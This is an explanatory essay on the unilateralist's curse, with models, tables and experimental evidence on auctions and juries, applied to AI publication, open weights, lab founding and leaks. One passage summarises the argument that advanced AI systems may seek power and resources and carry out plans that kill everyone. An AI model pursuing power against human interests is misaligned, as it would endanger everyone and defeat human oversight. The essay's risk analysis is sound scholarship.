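# The unilateralist's curse in AI publication, advocacy and lab founding

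## What is the unilateralist's curse?

The unilateralist's curse is the tendency for harmful actions to happen too often when any one of several well-meaning people can act alone and each relies on their own estimate of whether the action would do good. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) introduce the idea in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* with a hypothetical case. A group of scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally creates a variant of the virus that spreads through the air. Publishing the discovery could help other researchers develop defences, but it could also help someone build a devastating weapon. Most of the scientists think publication is too risky, but one disagrees and reveals the discovery at a conference.

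The scientists all have the same aim, and none of them wants to do harm. The one who talks may have thought about the matter as hard as the others. But any one of them could give the secret away, so the group ended up doing what its most optimistic member thought best. If publication was a mistake, each additional scientist who knows the secret adds another chance that someone will misjudge it as a good idea. In the simple model that Bostrom and colleagues use, a harmful action that a single actor would take about one time in six goes ahead more than half the time when any of five actors can take it.

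The unilateralist's curse assumes a group of actors who each want to act only if the action serves the common good. The action's value is the same whoever carries it out, and each actor estimates that value independently, with some random error. The actors are also in what the 2016 article calls a *unilateralist situation*, in which each member of a group can carry out or block an initiative regardless of what the others want.

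The argument also assumes that the actors are *naive*, a condition people often drop when they retell it. Naive actors act whenever their own estimate is positive, without asking why nobody else has acted. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that the central result depends on this assumption. An actor who asked why others hadn't acted would be more cautious.

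The problem arises only with harmful actions. If an action is good, it hardly matters that a few people are too timid to take it, because someone else very likely will, and only one person needs to act. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes a beneficial case in which a single state that found a way to keep advanced AI under control, and shared it, could expect other states to adopt it.

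### The winner's curse

The name is a variation on the "winner's curse", a term from the study of auctions. In the 1950s and 1960s, American oil companies bid for the right to drill at sites in the Gulf of Mexico. Engineers at one of them, Atlantic Richfield, noticed that the sites the company won usually held less oil than they had expected. Thaler and Imas (2025), in *Economics anomalies are interesting to read about, but do they matter?*, explain that the company won only where it outbid its rivals, which happened where its geologists were unusually hopeful, so the sites it won were a skewed sample of those it had assessed. Thaler (1988) credits three of the engineers, Capen, Clapp and Campbell, with the first published discussion of the effect, in 1971.

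Bazerman and Samuelson (1983), in *I Won the Auction But Don't Want the Prize*, produced the effect in an experiment with 419 business students at Boston University. In each of 12 classes, the students made sealed bids for four items, including 800 pennies and a pile of paper clips that the experimenters had assigned a cash value. Every item was worth $8.00, but the students did not know this. Their guesses averaged $5.13, and they bid less than they guessed. Even so, the average winning bid was $10.01, a loss of $2.01.

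Winning bids varied a lot around that average. In 22 of the 48 auctions, they averaged $8.00 or less. More tellingly, the number of rivals, which ranged from 3 to 25, made no significant difference to what the students bid. It should have made a difference, because outbidding 25 people is much stronger evidence of having guessed too high than outbidding three.

The winner's curse arises in an auction only when the item is worth roughly the same to everyone. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The quest for the perfect auction* (2020) contrasts a raw diamond, which every dealer wants for resale, with a charity dinner with a celebrity. The dealer who bids most for the diamond has probably overestimated its resale price, but the highest bidder for the dinner may just like the celebrity more. Similarly, the unilateralist's curse applies only when everyone is trying to estimate the same fact,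 namely whether an action would do good. If the scientist who talks differs from the others only in caring more about open science, it is much less clear that he has made this kind of error.

A bidder asks whether the purchase would be good for the bidder, while an actor in a unilateralist situation asks whether the action would be good for everyone. The losses also fall on different people. A bidder who overpays loses money to the seller. If the HIV details lead to a weapon, the whole world is harmed, including the colleagues who judged the matter correctly. Atlantic Richfield had good reason to notice its own errors because it paid for them, but someone whose mistake mostly harms strangers has less reason to learn from it.

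### Honest errors and the highest estimate

The unilateralist's curse can occur even when the person who acts is neither greedy nor prone to wishful thinking. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) discuss both flaws in footnotes to *The Unilateralist's Curse*, the working paper that preceded the article. Selfish actors can do damage even if their estimates are perfect, since what benefits them may hurt everyone else. An actor who habitually overrates new ideas may carry out a bad one even if nobody else is able to act. The curse is an additional problem that arises even when errors are symmetrical, so that people underestimate as often as they overestimate.

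General pessimism gives only limited protection against the curse. In a small group of overcautious people, the curse may even be useful because it offsets some of their timidity. But as long as an error large enough to overcome their pessimism is possible, adding more people makes it more likely that one of them will go ahead with something harmful.

Bostrom and colleagues call the curse the "obverse" of the jury theorem, the classic statement of the view that large groups judge better than small ones, published by the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785. Under the theorem, if each member of a group is more likely to be right than wrong, and their errors are independent, a majority vote becomes more reliable as the group grows. An average also tends to improve with more estimates, because errors in opposite directions cancel better. But the highest estimate tends to lie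 above the true value, and further above it as the group grows, because a bigger group is more likely to contain someone who is far too optimistic.

So the same people, with the same opinions, can be wise or foolish depending on how their opinions turn into action. Had the HIV scientists voted, the pessimistic majority would have kept the secret. (Whether the majority was right is another matter. A vote removes the tilt towards acting, and a group can still vote for the wrong thing.)

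### When one person can block

In some other groups, any one member can stop an initiative. This is called the *spoiler case*. *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2012) describes it as the same problem in reverse, because the most pessimistic member decides. These groups therefore block good initiatives too often.

The United Nations Security Council is the standard example. Each of its five permanent members can veto any resolution that is not procedural. In 2011 the United States vetoed a draft condemning Israeli settlements in Palestinian territory, arguing that it would hinder peace talks. If that estimate was honest but mistaken, one member's error overrode the better judgment of the rest. Bostrom and colleagues, who use this example, concede that some vetoes presumably reflect national interest. The Council is therefore an imperfect illustration,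 because the pure spoiler case assumes that everyone wants the same thing.

### Races, free-riding and recklessness

The competition between AI companies, or between the United States and China, is mostly a race rather than a case of the unilateralist's curse, though people often describe it as the curse. In a race, each competitor may believe that hurrying is dangerous and hurry anyway, for fear that a rival will get there first. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes each developer in the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual work, as cutting back on safety to keep a rival from dominating. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that, if researchers' estimates of the danger are even roughly right, such a race is irrational for every participant, including the one who expects to win.

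The two problems differ in what would happen if everyone learned the true consequences of the action. In the HIV case, the disagreement would disappear, and nobody would publish if publication were harmful. Two racing companies might carry on, because each would still be afraid of losing to the other. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), for instance, a state chooses its policy by working out the best response to what its rival does, whereas a naive actor in the HIV group makes no such calculation. Real decisions can involve both problems. The head of a company may be unusually optimistic about the risks and also fear the competition.

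Free-riding is the opposite failure to the unilateralist's curse. People leave others to pay for something that benefits everybody, so too little of it gets done. Climate policy has examples of both. Cutting emissions is expensive, and every country would like the others to do it. But spraying sulphate particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet is cheap enough for any country to do alone. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, uses spraying to explain the curse. If each country decides for itself, the one with the lowest estimate of the costs and the highest estimate of the benefits will probably start. The remedies for the two problems overlap. Armstrong observes that the slow international negotiations countries use for problems such as pollution also make them share information and compare estimates, which works against the curse.

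Recklessness is a fault in one person, who takes a risk without checking it or without caring. The scientist who talked at the conference need not have been reckless. If ten equally careful people assess the same uncertain action, their estimates will still differ, and someone's will be the highest. More care makes the errors smaller, but the person with the highest estimate still decides whether the action happens.

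### Where the idea came from, and why it matters for AI

The term was in use at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute by 2012, when Armstrong wrote his report as an addendum to a paper that Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg were still preparing. They released a working paper in 2013, and the journal *Social Epistemology* published the finished article online in January 2016. Their proposed remedy is a "principle of conformity", under which people in a unilateralist situation should become less likely to act alone, by just enough to remove the group's bias. They take most of their examples from biology, nuclear physics and the environment, and do not discuss AI. Armstrong applied the curse to AI in his reply the same year. He thought the curse matters most where society has no safeguards, and he named future AI (explicitly not the AI of 2016) as a new and under-regulated technology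 with a small chance of extreme harm.

Some people think that harm could be as severe as human extinction. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) summarises their argument that developers may by default build systems whose goals conflict with human values, and that such systems may learn to seek power and resources because these are useful for almost any goal. A system far more capable than people could then carry out plans that kill everyone. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) illustrates this path with a fictional scenario involving bioweapons and drones.

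Researchers disagree about how likely this is. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* cites survey data from over 2,700 researchers, of whom between 38% and 51.4% saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, while the rest put the chance lower. With estimates so far apart, it matters a great deal whether a decision follows the average estimate or the most optimistic one.

Several kinds of decision in AI may be subject to the curse. A researcher who finds a dangerous technique can publish it, even if others found it earlier and kept quiet. A company can release a model as *open weights*, publishing the trained model's parameters for anyone to download, and cannot recall them afterwards. Founders who believe they would be more careful than the existing companies can start another *frontier lab*, a company that trains the most capable models of its time. An employee can quit, or a whole company can halt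 development, because they think the work is too dangerous, though their peers disagree. A campaigner can make a public claim about extinction that affects how people respond to everyone else in the same cause. An employee can leak confidential documents that every colleague with the same access has kept private.

The 2016 article includes close parallels to both publishing and leaking. The HIV scientists face much the same choice as an AI researcher with a dangerous technique. Bostrom and colleagues also discuss news organisations that hold secret government files, such as those from WikiLeaks and Edward Snowden, and note that the more journalists have the material, the more likely one of them is to publish it.

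## How large is the effect, and when does it arise?

The unilateralist's curse can be strong even in a small group. Bostrom and colleagues estimate its size with a model based only on how good or bad the action really is, how far off people's estimates of that are, and how many people can act.

### The naive model

The action has a true value, V*, which is positive if the action would do good and negative if it would do harm. Nobody knows V*. Each of N actors makes an estimate equal to V* plus a random error, which is independent of the other actors' errors. The actors are naive, so each acts if their own estimate is above zero.

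Suppose V* is −1. An actor will think the action is good only if their error is greater than +1, which is enough to hide the harm. For any harmful action, the error has to be greater than −V*. If F(x) is the probability that an error is below x, the chance that one actor makes this mistake is

p = 1 − F(−V*).

Nothing happens only if every actor avoids the mistake. Each of them avoids it with probability F(−V*), so all N avoid it with probability F(−V*)^N. The chance that at least one goes ahead is therefore

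P = 1 − F(−V*)^N.

Bostrom and colleagues assume that errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1, so about two-thirds of estimates fall within 1 of the truth. When V* is −1, a single actor avoids the mistake 84.1% of the time, but five actors all avoid it only 42% of the time (0.841⁵ ≈ 0.42). That leaves a 58% chance that at least one of them acts. The table gives the same calculation for other group sizes and for milder and more serious harms.

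| Actors able to act | V* = −0.5 | V* = −1 | V* = −2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 31% | 16% | 2% |
| 2 | 52% | 29% | 5% |
| 4 | 77% | 50% | 9% |
| 5 | 84% | 58% | 11% |
| 10 | 98% | 82% | 21% |
| 20 | more than 99% | 97% | 37% |

(The 2016 article has the risk passing 50% at four actors when V* is −1. The formula gives 49.9%, so strictly it takes a fifth.)

V* is measured in units of the typical error, so V* = −1 describes an action whose harm is about as large as the usual mistake in estimating it. If better evidence halved the five actors' typical error, the same harm would be twice as large relative to that error, and the risk would fall from 58% to 11%.

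The reverse happens when evidence is poor. Armstrong discusses *tail risks*, which are small chances of extreme harm. Such disasters are so rare that there is little data on them, so estimates depend heavily on each person's theoretical model and vary widely. In the naive model, that means larger errors and a higher chance that someone's error hides the harm.

### Mild harms and severe harms

Slightly harmful actions go ahead more often than very harmful ones, because a small error is enough to make them look good. With five actors, an action worth −0.1 happens 95% of the time, whereas one worth −3 happens less than 1%. But the action worth −3 does thirty times as much damage if it happens.

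The expected loss is the harm multiplied by its probability. For five actors, it is about 0.10 when V* is −0.1, 0.58 when V* is −1, and 0.02 when V* is −3. Moderately bad actions therefore produce the largest expected loss, because they are harmful enough to matter and still easy to misjudge. In a larger group, the peak moves towards worse actions. With twenty actors, the expected loss peaks at 1.14 when V* is about −1.4, roughly double the highest figure for five.

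The low figure for very bad actions is only weakly reassuring because it assumes that errors follow a bell curve, in which very large errors are extremely rare. People may make large errors more often. For example, a researcher could overlook the one way in which a technique is dangerous and so miss nearly all of the harm. If each of twenty actors had a 2% chance of such an oversight, the chance that at least one would go ahead would be 33%, however severe the harm.

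In their 2013 working paper, Bostrom and colleagues prove that the risk of someone taking a harmful action approaches 100% as the group grows, with one exception. If errors have a maximum size and even the largest could not make the action look good, nobody will take it.

### What happens to good actions

If V* is +1, a single actor wrongly holds back 16% of the time. Five actors miss the opportunity only if all five make that mistake, which happens about once in 10,000 cases.

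A larger group is more likely to carry out good actions, which partly offsets the harm it does by carrying out more bad ones. If half of all proposed actions are worth +1 and half are worth −1, one naive actor working alone gains an average of 0.34 per proposal. Adding a second actor doesn't change the average, because the pair carries out exactly as many extra bad actions as extra good ones. Each additional actor after that lowers the average. Five actors gain 0.21 per proposal, and twenty gain only 0.02, because they carry out nearly every proposal, good or bad.

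The result depends on how many proposals are good. If more than about 73% of them were worth +1 and the rest −1, five naive actors would do better than one. So having fewer people able to act isn't always safer for the world. It depends on what they are likely to propose and how bad the failures are compared with the missed opportunities.

Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, study the same trade-off in committees of AI systems that accept or reject proposals. Under one of their rules, a single member's approval is enough to accept a proposal, which creates a unilateralist situation. They conclude that permissive rules suit tasks such as sorting through ideas, where missing a good one is the worse mistake, and that strict rules suit safety reviews, where letting something bad through is worse.

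Armstrong makes a similar point about entrepreneurs, who pursue ideas that most people think are worthless. Most of those ideas probably are worthless, and the curse gives each entrepreneur a reason to expect failure. But society may still benefit when many people try, since a failed start-up usually does little damage to anyone else.

### When actors share their errors

The figures so far assume that the actors' errors are independent. If all five rely on the same analysis and add nothing of their own, they share a single error and behave like one person. The chance that at least one of them acts when V* is −1 then falls from 58% back to 16%, but the chance that all five miss an action worth +1 rises from one in 10,000 to 16%.

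In most real groups, members' errors are partly correlated. Li and Hai model each member's error as partly common to the whole group and partly the member's own. They prove that, when one approval is enough, the formula for independent errors gives the highest possible risk. The risk falls steadily as the correlation rises, and at perfect correlation it equals the risk from a single member.

In the example where V* is −1, a correlation of 0.6 between the actors' errors lowers the chance that at least one of five goes ahead from 58% to about 38% under their model. With twenty actors, the chance is about 58%, the same as for five independent ones. Li and Hai also show that, with any correlation short of perfect, the risk still approaches 100% as the group grows.

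Some evidence on how strongly errors correlate in practice comes from AI models, which matters here if the people deciding rely on AI for advice. Li and Hai collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models on tasks such as checking facts and reviewing code. The average correlation between openly available models from different families was about 0.6, excluding pairs in which one model approved or rejected almost everything. When they asked the same model repeatedly, the median correlation was 1.00, so asking again added almost no information.

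*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports even higher correlations, between 0.74 and 0.82, for the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 568 questions. Part of that is probably because the study measures error as the forecast minus the outcome. If two forecasters both sensibly give an event a 60% chance and it doesn't occur, their errors are identical. So the figures do not show that the models reason alike to quite that extent. Still, five people who each consult a different AI model may have far fewer than five independent opinions.

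Shared errors also make it more likely that everyone in a group is wrong together, and a vote can't catch the mistake when nobody disagrees. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulates panels of 14 advisers, each of whom is right 70% of the time. All 14 are wrong together about once in 20 million cases if their errors are independent, about once in 2,000 if the correlation is 0.2, and about once in 66 if it is 0.5.

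With a shared bias, the actors still make separate errors, but all their estimates also lean the same way. If everyone overrates an action by half a standard deviation, one worth −1 looks on average like one worth −0.5, and the chance that at least one of five actors takes it rises from 58% to about 84%. Only some of this increase is due to the curse, since the same optimism would nearly double the risk from a single actor, from 16% to 31%.

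If everyone is too pessimistic by the same amount, the risk from five actors drops to 29%, but thirteen such actors pose about the same risk as five unbiased ones.

### What reversibility changes

Being able to reverse an action reduces the harm from a mistake, but it doesn't change the chance that a naive actor takes the action if the estimates stay the same. Suppose others can undo an action worth −1 after it has done a tenth of its damage, with no further loss. At least one of five actors still goes ahead 58% of the time, but the expected loss falls from 0.58 to about 0.06.

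Bostrom and colleagues point out that undoing bad initiatives wastes resources, and that the damage may be complete before anyone notices it. One side might even end up repeatedly undoing what the other has done, which would waste more resources.

*Hard-to-reverse decisions destroy option value* (2017), an essay on strategy for the effective altruism movement, recommends avoiding or delaying hard-to-reverse decisions when uncertainty is high. The usual reason is that people who wait can still act later, but they can't go back once they have acted. *Adding important nuances to preserve option value arguments* sets out this reasoning and then qualifies it.

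That reasoning is weaker in a unilateralist situation, because the option to wait lasts only as long as everyone waits. Waiting also gives people more chances to make a mistake. Suppose five actors reconsider an irreversible action once a year for four years, and their errors are independent each time. That makes twenty estimates, so the risk that someone acts when V* is −1 rises from 58% to 97%. This is an upper limit, since people who misjudge something one year tend to misjudge it in the same way the next. Delay can still be worthwhile if the actors use the time to find better evidence and so make smaller errors, but if they learn nothing, it mainly adds chances for someone to act by mistake.

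### One button or many

People who invoke the curse often forget to ask whether anyone else could have acted. A thought experiment from an online forum shows why this matters. In one version, a thousand thoughtful people each have a button that would make all mosquitoes disappear, and they all know about each other. In the other, only one person has a button.

The person with the only button may be wrong about mosquitoes, but their situation gives no reason to think their estimate is unusually high. They can reasonably decide by weighing the benefits and harms as they see them.

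Someone who is one of a thousand has more to think about. If anyone else presses, the mosquitoes disappear anyway. Their own choice changes the outcome only in the *decisive case*, in which nobody else acts. But if 999 other thoughtful people have considered the question and left their buttons alone, that is strong evidence that pressing is a bad idea. (How far such a person should adjust their estimate is the subject of the next section.)

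If eliminating mosquitoes had a value of −3, a single naive person with a button to do it would press it about once in 740 cases. With a thousand naive people who each had a button, the chance that at least one of them would press it is 74%.

The size of the effect depends on how many people had a real opportunity to act. If the other 999 buttons were in boxes that nobody had opened, we could learn nothing about mosquitoes from the fact that no one had pressed them. Similarly, if hardly anyone has thought of an idea, we can learn little from the fact that others haven't carried it out, even if thousands of people have the skills to do so. Counting everyone who could have acted in principle can therefore overstate the curse.

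We can also undercount the people whose judgments matter. Bostrom and colleagues observe, when discussing who should have a vote, that some people may be unable to take an action because they decided earlier that it was a bad idea and so never developed the means. Suppose that a thousand people had considered building a mosquito button and all but one had refused. Only one person would have a button, but the refusals would still be evidence against pressing it. It can be hard to tell whether a real case is like this. For example, few other donors could have made the grant that won Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, a seat on OpenAI's board, but we can't infer from that alone how many people had considered the idea and rejected it.

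### Five questions to ask about a case

The naive model fits a real decision best when the answers to the first four questions below are yes and the answer to the fifth is no.

1. **Can one actor suffice?** Armstrong gives the example of a researcher who uses a computer to search for malaria drugs and finds a promising molecule with possible side effects. The researcher should almost certainly pass it on for further testing, because later stages exist largely to catch such dangers. One person's optimism can start the process but can't put the drug on sale. By contrast, a large technology company can release a product to an enormous number of people before any regulator reacts.

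2. **Could others have acted?** They must have had the means and have considered using them. People who rejected the idea at an earlier stage count too, even if they can no longer carry it out.

3. **Are their errors independent?** Ten people who have read the same report and drawn the same conclusion may provide little more evidence than one. If they reached their views separately, their restraint means much more, and so does the danger that one of them will make an unusually large error.

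4. **Do they share the aim?** If the others held back because acting would have hurt their careers, their restraint says little about whether the action would do good. In the working paper, Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge this doubt about Galileo, whose case resembles the curse only if those who could have done what he did were also concerned with the common good. They add that it is unclear how many such people there were.

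5. **Does the action's value depend on who takes it?** The model assumes that it doesn't. Publishing a formula has much the same effect whoever does it, but an organisation may do good under one leader and harm under another. Someone with a rare skill can therefore have a good reason to go ahead where others were right to hold back. Of course, the belief that one would do it better than everyone else is also an estimate, and the people who act on it are likely to be those who overrate themselves the most.

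## Can people escape the curse by adjusting their own judgment?

Without consulting anyone, people can weaken the unilateralist's curse, but not remove it, by demanding stronger evidence before they act. The method comes from auctions, where bidders protect themselves against the winner's curse by bidding less than they think the item is worth, which economists call *bid shading*.

### Why winning is bad news

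The "wallet game" shows how far below their own estimate a bidder should bid. Two people each look inside their own wallet and then bid for the combined contents of both. Suppose each wallet is equally likely to hold any amount from $0 to $100. The other wallet holds $50 on average, so a bidder with $20 might estimate the total at $70. But if both people use the same rule and bid more when they have more, the bidder with $20 wins only when the other has less than $20, which makes the prize worth less than $40.

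So $70 is a fair estimate of what the wallets contain, but a bad one if this bidder wins. *Cursed yet Satisfied Agents* (2021), a paper on designing auctions for people who make this mistake, cites experiments in which players of the wallet game mostly behaved like this bidder.

Takeovers work the same way. *How Much Due Diligence Before You Bid?* (2026) models two bidders competing for a company whose value neither knows. Winning is evidence that the company is worth less than the winner estimated, so a rational bidder estimates its value assuming the bid wins and offers no more than that. The correction grows with the number of rivals. If errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the highest of five estimates is on average 1.16 too high, and the highest of 25 is 1.97 too high.

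### Raising the threshold for action

A scientist deciding whether to publish a dangerous result can make a similar correction. She can ask what publication would be worth if all the others who could publish it had considered doing so and held back, because her decision changes the outcome only in that case.

How much stronger should the evidence be? Suppose N actors all use the same action threshold, T, and each acts if their own estimate is above it. Now take an actor whose estimate is exactly T. If acting had a positive expected value for this actor in the decisive case, the threshold would be too high, because someone with a slightly lower estimate should act too. If the expected value were negative, the threshold would be too low. At the best threshold it is therefore zero:

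E(V* | own estimate = T, and the other N − 1 estimates are below T) = 0.

Written out in full, the condition is

∫ V · g(V) · f(T − V) · F(T − V)^(N−1) dV = 0.

Here g(V) is how likely the value V was before anyone looked at the evidence, f(T − V) is how likely an actor is to estimate T if the true value is V, and the last term is the chance that everyone else estimates a value below T. Choosing the T that maximizes the group's expected gain gives the same equation.

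Bostrom and colleagues calculate the threshold for a case in which actions are as likely to be good as bad. Before anyone sees the evidence, the action's true value, V*, follows a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The errors in the actors' estimates follow the same curve. A single actor should act on any estimate above zero. With two actors, the threshold rises to 0.54, and with four it is about 1.

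An estimate of 1 is one typical error above zero. A lone actor with this estimate would put the chance that the action does good at 76%. So each of four actors should wait until their own evidence, taken alone, makes the action 76% likely to do good, whereas a lone actor needs only a little over 50%. The table shows the effect of this higher threshold on a harmful action worth −1 and a good one worth +1.

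| Actors | Action threshold | Confidence each actor needs | Harmful action happens: naive | Harmful action happens: raised threshold | Good action happens: naive | Good action happens: raised threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 16% | 16% | 84% | 84% |
| 2 | 0.54 | 65% | 29% | 12% | 97% | 90% |
| 4 | 1.00 | 76% | 50% | 9% | more than 99% | 94% |

Four actors who use the raised threshold do better than one actor on both counts, which naive actors never do. The raised threshold means only people with strong evidence act, and if the action is good, a larger group is more likely to include someone with such evidence.

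The table assumes everyone makes the same adjustment. If three of the four are naive, their silence is much stronger evidence, because it means all three estimates were below zero, not just below 1. By my calculation from the same formula, the fourth person should then act only if their estimate is above about 2.5. But if the other three would never act regardless of their estimates, their silence is not evidence, and the right threshold is zero again. So the size of the correction depends on how the others decide, as well as on how many there are.

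### When the evidence is a simple yes or no

*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* uses a different model, in which scientists decide whether to write a dangerous paper. It adapts a jury model from Feddersen and Pesendorfer's *Convicting the Innocent* (1998), which showed that rational jurors will sometimes vote against their own reading of the evidence.

The paper is equally likely to do good or harm. Each of n scientists privately gets a favourable or unfavourable signal about it, which is correct with probability p. They all have the same goal, and publishing a harmful paper is as bad as withholding a good one. The paper appears if at least one of them writes it.

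Suppose everyone follows their own signal. In the decisive case, a scientist with a favourable signal must imagine that the other n − 1 all had unfavourable ones. One of those cancels the favourable signal, which leaves n − 2 signals against the paper. The chance that it is good is then

P(good) = 1 / (1 + (p/(1 − p))^(n−2)).

With five scientists and signals that are right 75% of the time, this probability is 1/28, or under 4%. So if the others follow their signals, the scientist with the favourable signal should keep quiet. "Always follow your signal" can't be a stable rule for the group, because each member would do better by departing from it.

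Always staying silent fails too. If everyone stays silent whatever they think, their silence gives no information about the paper. A scientist with a favourable signal is then back to a 75% chance that the paper is good, and should write it.

The way out is for scientists with favourable signals to write only some of the time. If each does so with probability r, silence is weak evidence against the paper, since it may come from someone who had a favourable signal and happened not to write. The right r is the one at which everyone else's silence exactly offsets one's own favourable signal:

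p(1 − pr)^(n−1) = (1 − p)(1 − (1 − p)r)^(n−1).

For 15 scientists with 75% accuracy, r is about 0.145, so each scientist with a favourable signal writes about 15% of the time. A harmful paper appears about 43% of the time, and a good one fails to appear about 18% of the time. If all 15 were naive, a harmful paper would appear about 99% of the time and a good one would almost always appear.

This is a big improvement, but publishing 43% of harmful papers is still a lot. Averaged over good and harmful papers, the 15 rational scientists are wrong 30% of the time, while a single scientist following a single signal would be wrong 25% of the time. Adding more scientists barely changes the result. As the group grows without limit, it publishes about 42% of harmful papers and withholds about 19% of good ones.

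Extra people help in the bell-curve model but not here because a yes-or-no signal doesn't vary in strength. In the bell-curve model, a scientist with overwhelming evidence can act while one with slight evidence waits. Here all favourable signals look the same, so scientists can be more cautious only by ignoring some of them at random. Most real evidence comes in degrees, so I find the bell-curve model more realistic in this respect.

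The balance also depends on how bad each mistake is. If publishing a harmful paper is one and a half times as bad as withholding a good one, the 15 scientists publish harmful papers about 30% of the time and withhold good ones about 33% of the time. If it is at least three times as bad, nobody ever publishes. When withholding a good paper is the worse mistake, following one's signal can be rational. With three scientists and 60% accuracy, the paper has a 40% chance of being good in the decisive case, which is high enough to justify publishing if withholding a good paper is nine times as bad as publishing a harmful one.

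Armstrong's 2012 report proves more generally that if identical actors can't communicate, the best strategy for them all to share is also an equilibrium, meaning that no one can improve the outcome by changing only their own behaviour. But when the strategy involves chance, the equilibrium is weak. Any one of the 15 scientists could start writing every time they had a favourable signal without making the expected outcome worse, but if they all did, they would be back to 99%.

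Armstrong adds that actors could plausibly do better if they had different roles. In this case, if 14 of the scientists left the decision to the fifteenth, the group would be wrong 25% of the time rather than 30%. But they would have to agree on who would decide, so they would no longer just be adjusting their own judgment.

### Do people reason this way?

Jury experiments provide some of the best evidence that people can reason from the decisive case. When a conviction must be unanimous, any juror can block it, making this a spoiler case. A juror's vote changes the verdict only if all the others vote to convict, and their votes are evidence of guilt. So a juror who privately leans towards innocence should sometimes vote to convict.

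Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, tested this with groups of three or six people. They varied whether the equivalent of a conviction needed a majority or a unanimous vote, and whether the group could deliberate first. Under unanimity, a large fraction of participants voted to convict even though their own information pointed to innocence, roughly as the theory predicts.

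Unlike real jurors, participants in such experiments usually know exactly how accurate their information is. Li and Suzuki (2015), in *Jury Voting without Objective Probability*, didn't tell participants this and found that they still voted strategically. Strategic voting seems to be weaker in bigger groups, or at least weaker than theory predicts. *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting* found this gap between theory and behavior using larger juries than earlier work and requiring stronger proof for conviction.

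The groups' verdicts fit the theory less well than the individual votes did. In theory, unanimous juries should convict more innocent defendants than majority juries do. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decisions* (McKelvey and Palfrey 2000), a working paper on the same experiments, reports that they convicted fewer, and explains this by allowing for random mistakes in voting. Under unanimity, one mistaken vote to acquit prevents a conviction. Among scientists who could each publish a dangerous paper, random mistakes would make its release more likely, because one mistaken decision to publish is enough.

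People may also change decisive votes for a less flattering reason, which is to avoid ending without a decision. Davenport and Winet (2022), in *Pivotal voting*, think jurors did this in Louisiana, where juries could convict with ten votes out of twelve until 2018. Of the 1,960 verdicts they examined, 17% ended with exactly ten votes to convict, but fewer than 1% ended with nine, which would have meant a hung jury.

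The court data alone can't establish this, because juries may keep talking when they have nine votes and stop when they reach ten. But Davenport and Winet found the same tendency in a laboratory study of 261 people deciding whether to punish someone for selfishness. Those who could tip the group into a punishment were more likely to vote for it, even when they had the same information about how others had voted. In another study, of 1,633 people, those with the deciding vote also came to believe that the punishment was more deserved. A parallel study of acquittals found no such effect, so this isn't a general urge to settle things. Still, the punishment studies show that having the deciding vote can change people's minds without giving them new evidence.

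#### Evidence from markets

Experiments on buying and selling are more discouraging. In one of them, the takeover game, a buyer makes a single offer for a company whose value only the seller knows. The company is worth 50% more to the buyer than to the seller. Suppose its value to the seller is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. On average it is worth $75 to the buyer, so an offer of $60 looks profitable. But the seller accepts $60 only when the company is worth less than that to the seller. Companies sold at this price are worth an average of $30 to the seller and $45 to the buyer, so the buyer loses an average of $15. With any offer up to $100, the buyer loses a quarter of the price on average.

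Cohen and Li (2026), in *Cursed Rationalizability*, review these experiments and report that buyers offer far too much. Keenness to buy doesn't explain this alone, because Holt and Sherman, in a 1994 experiment that Cohen and Li reanalyse, could make people offer either too much or too little by changing the range of possible values. We'd expect both errors from buyers who ignore what the seller's acceptance reveals.

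Professional experience doesn't necessarily help. Dyer and colleagues ran laboratory auctions in 1989 with managers from construction firms, who bid for contracts for a living. The managers fell for the winner's curse and did no better than students. Cohen and Li think it plausible that the managers relied on rules of thumb at work and failed to apply them in an unfamiliar setting. In other laboratory auctions, people still fell for the curse when the stakes were high or when they had moderate experience, and the effect faded only among those who had played a great deal.

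Bidders for real oil leases seem to do better. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* cites research by Hendricks and colleagues (2003), who found that firms bidding in federal auctions behaved quite rationally. This may not conflict with the laboratory results, because oil companies bid repeatedly and eventually learn from drilling how much oil each site held. A scientist who discovers a dangerous technique may face such a decision only once, and may never find out what would have happened otherwise. The scientist's position seems to me much closer to that of a construction manager in a laboratory than to an oil company's.

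#### What goes wrong in people's reasoning

The economists Eyster and Rabin published a model of this mistake in 2005, called *cursed equilibrium*. A "cursed" player correctly predicts how often other people will act, but treats their behaviour as unrelated to what they know.

Cohen and Li give an example that is close to the unilateralist's curse. Conditions are good three times in four. One player knows whether they are good and enters only if they are. A second player doesn't know and must decide whether to enter. Entering earns the second player 1 if the informed player also enters. If the informed player stays out, entering loses 1 in good conditions and 5 in bad ones.

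The informed player stays out only when conditions are bad, so the second player should expect to gain 1 three-quarters of the time and lose 5 the rest. That is an average loss of 0.5, so it is better not to enter. A cursed player also expects the other to stay out a quarter of the time, but doesn't connect this with the conditions. They therefore expect to lose only 2 when entering alone, which is the average of the losses in good and bad conditions, weighted by how common each is. They enter because they expect to gain 0.25 on average.

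A fully cursed person in a unilateralist situation behaves exactly like a naive actor. They may realise that their colleagues will probably keep quiet, but they don't treat that as a reason to think less of the action. People can also make this mistake to a lesser degree. In the decisive case of the example with five scientists, a fully rational scientist with a favourable signal puts the chance that the paper is good at under 4%, and a fully cursed one puts it at 75%. Someone halfway between would put it at 39%, and so would still hold back.

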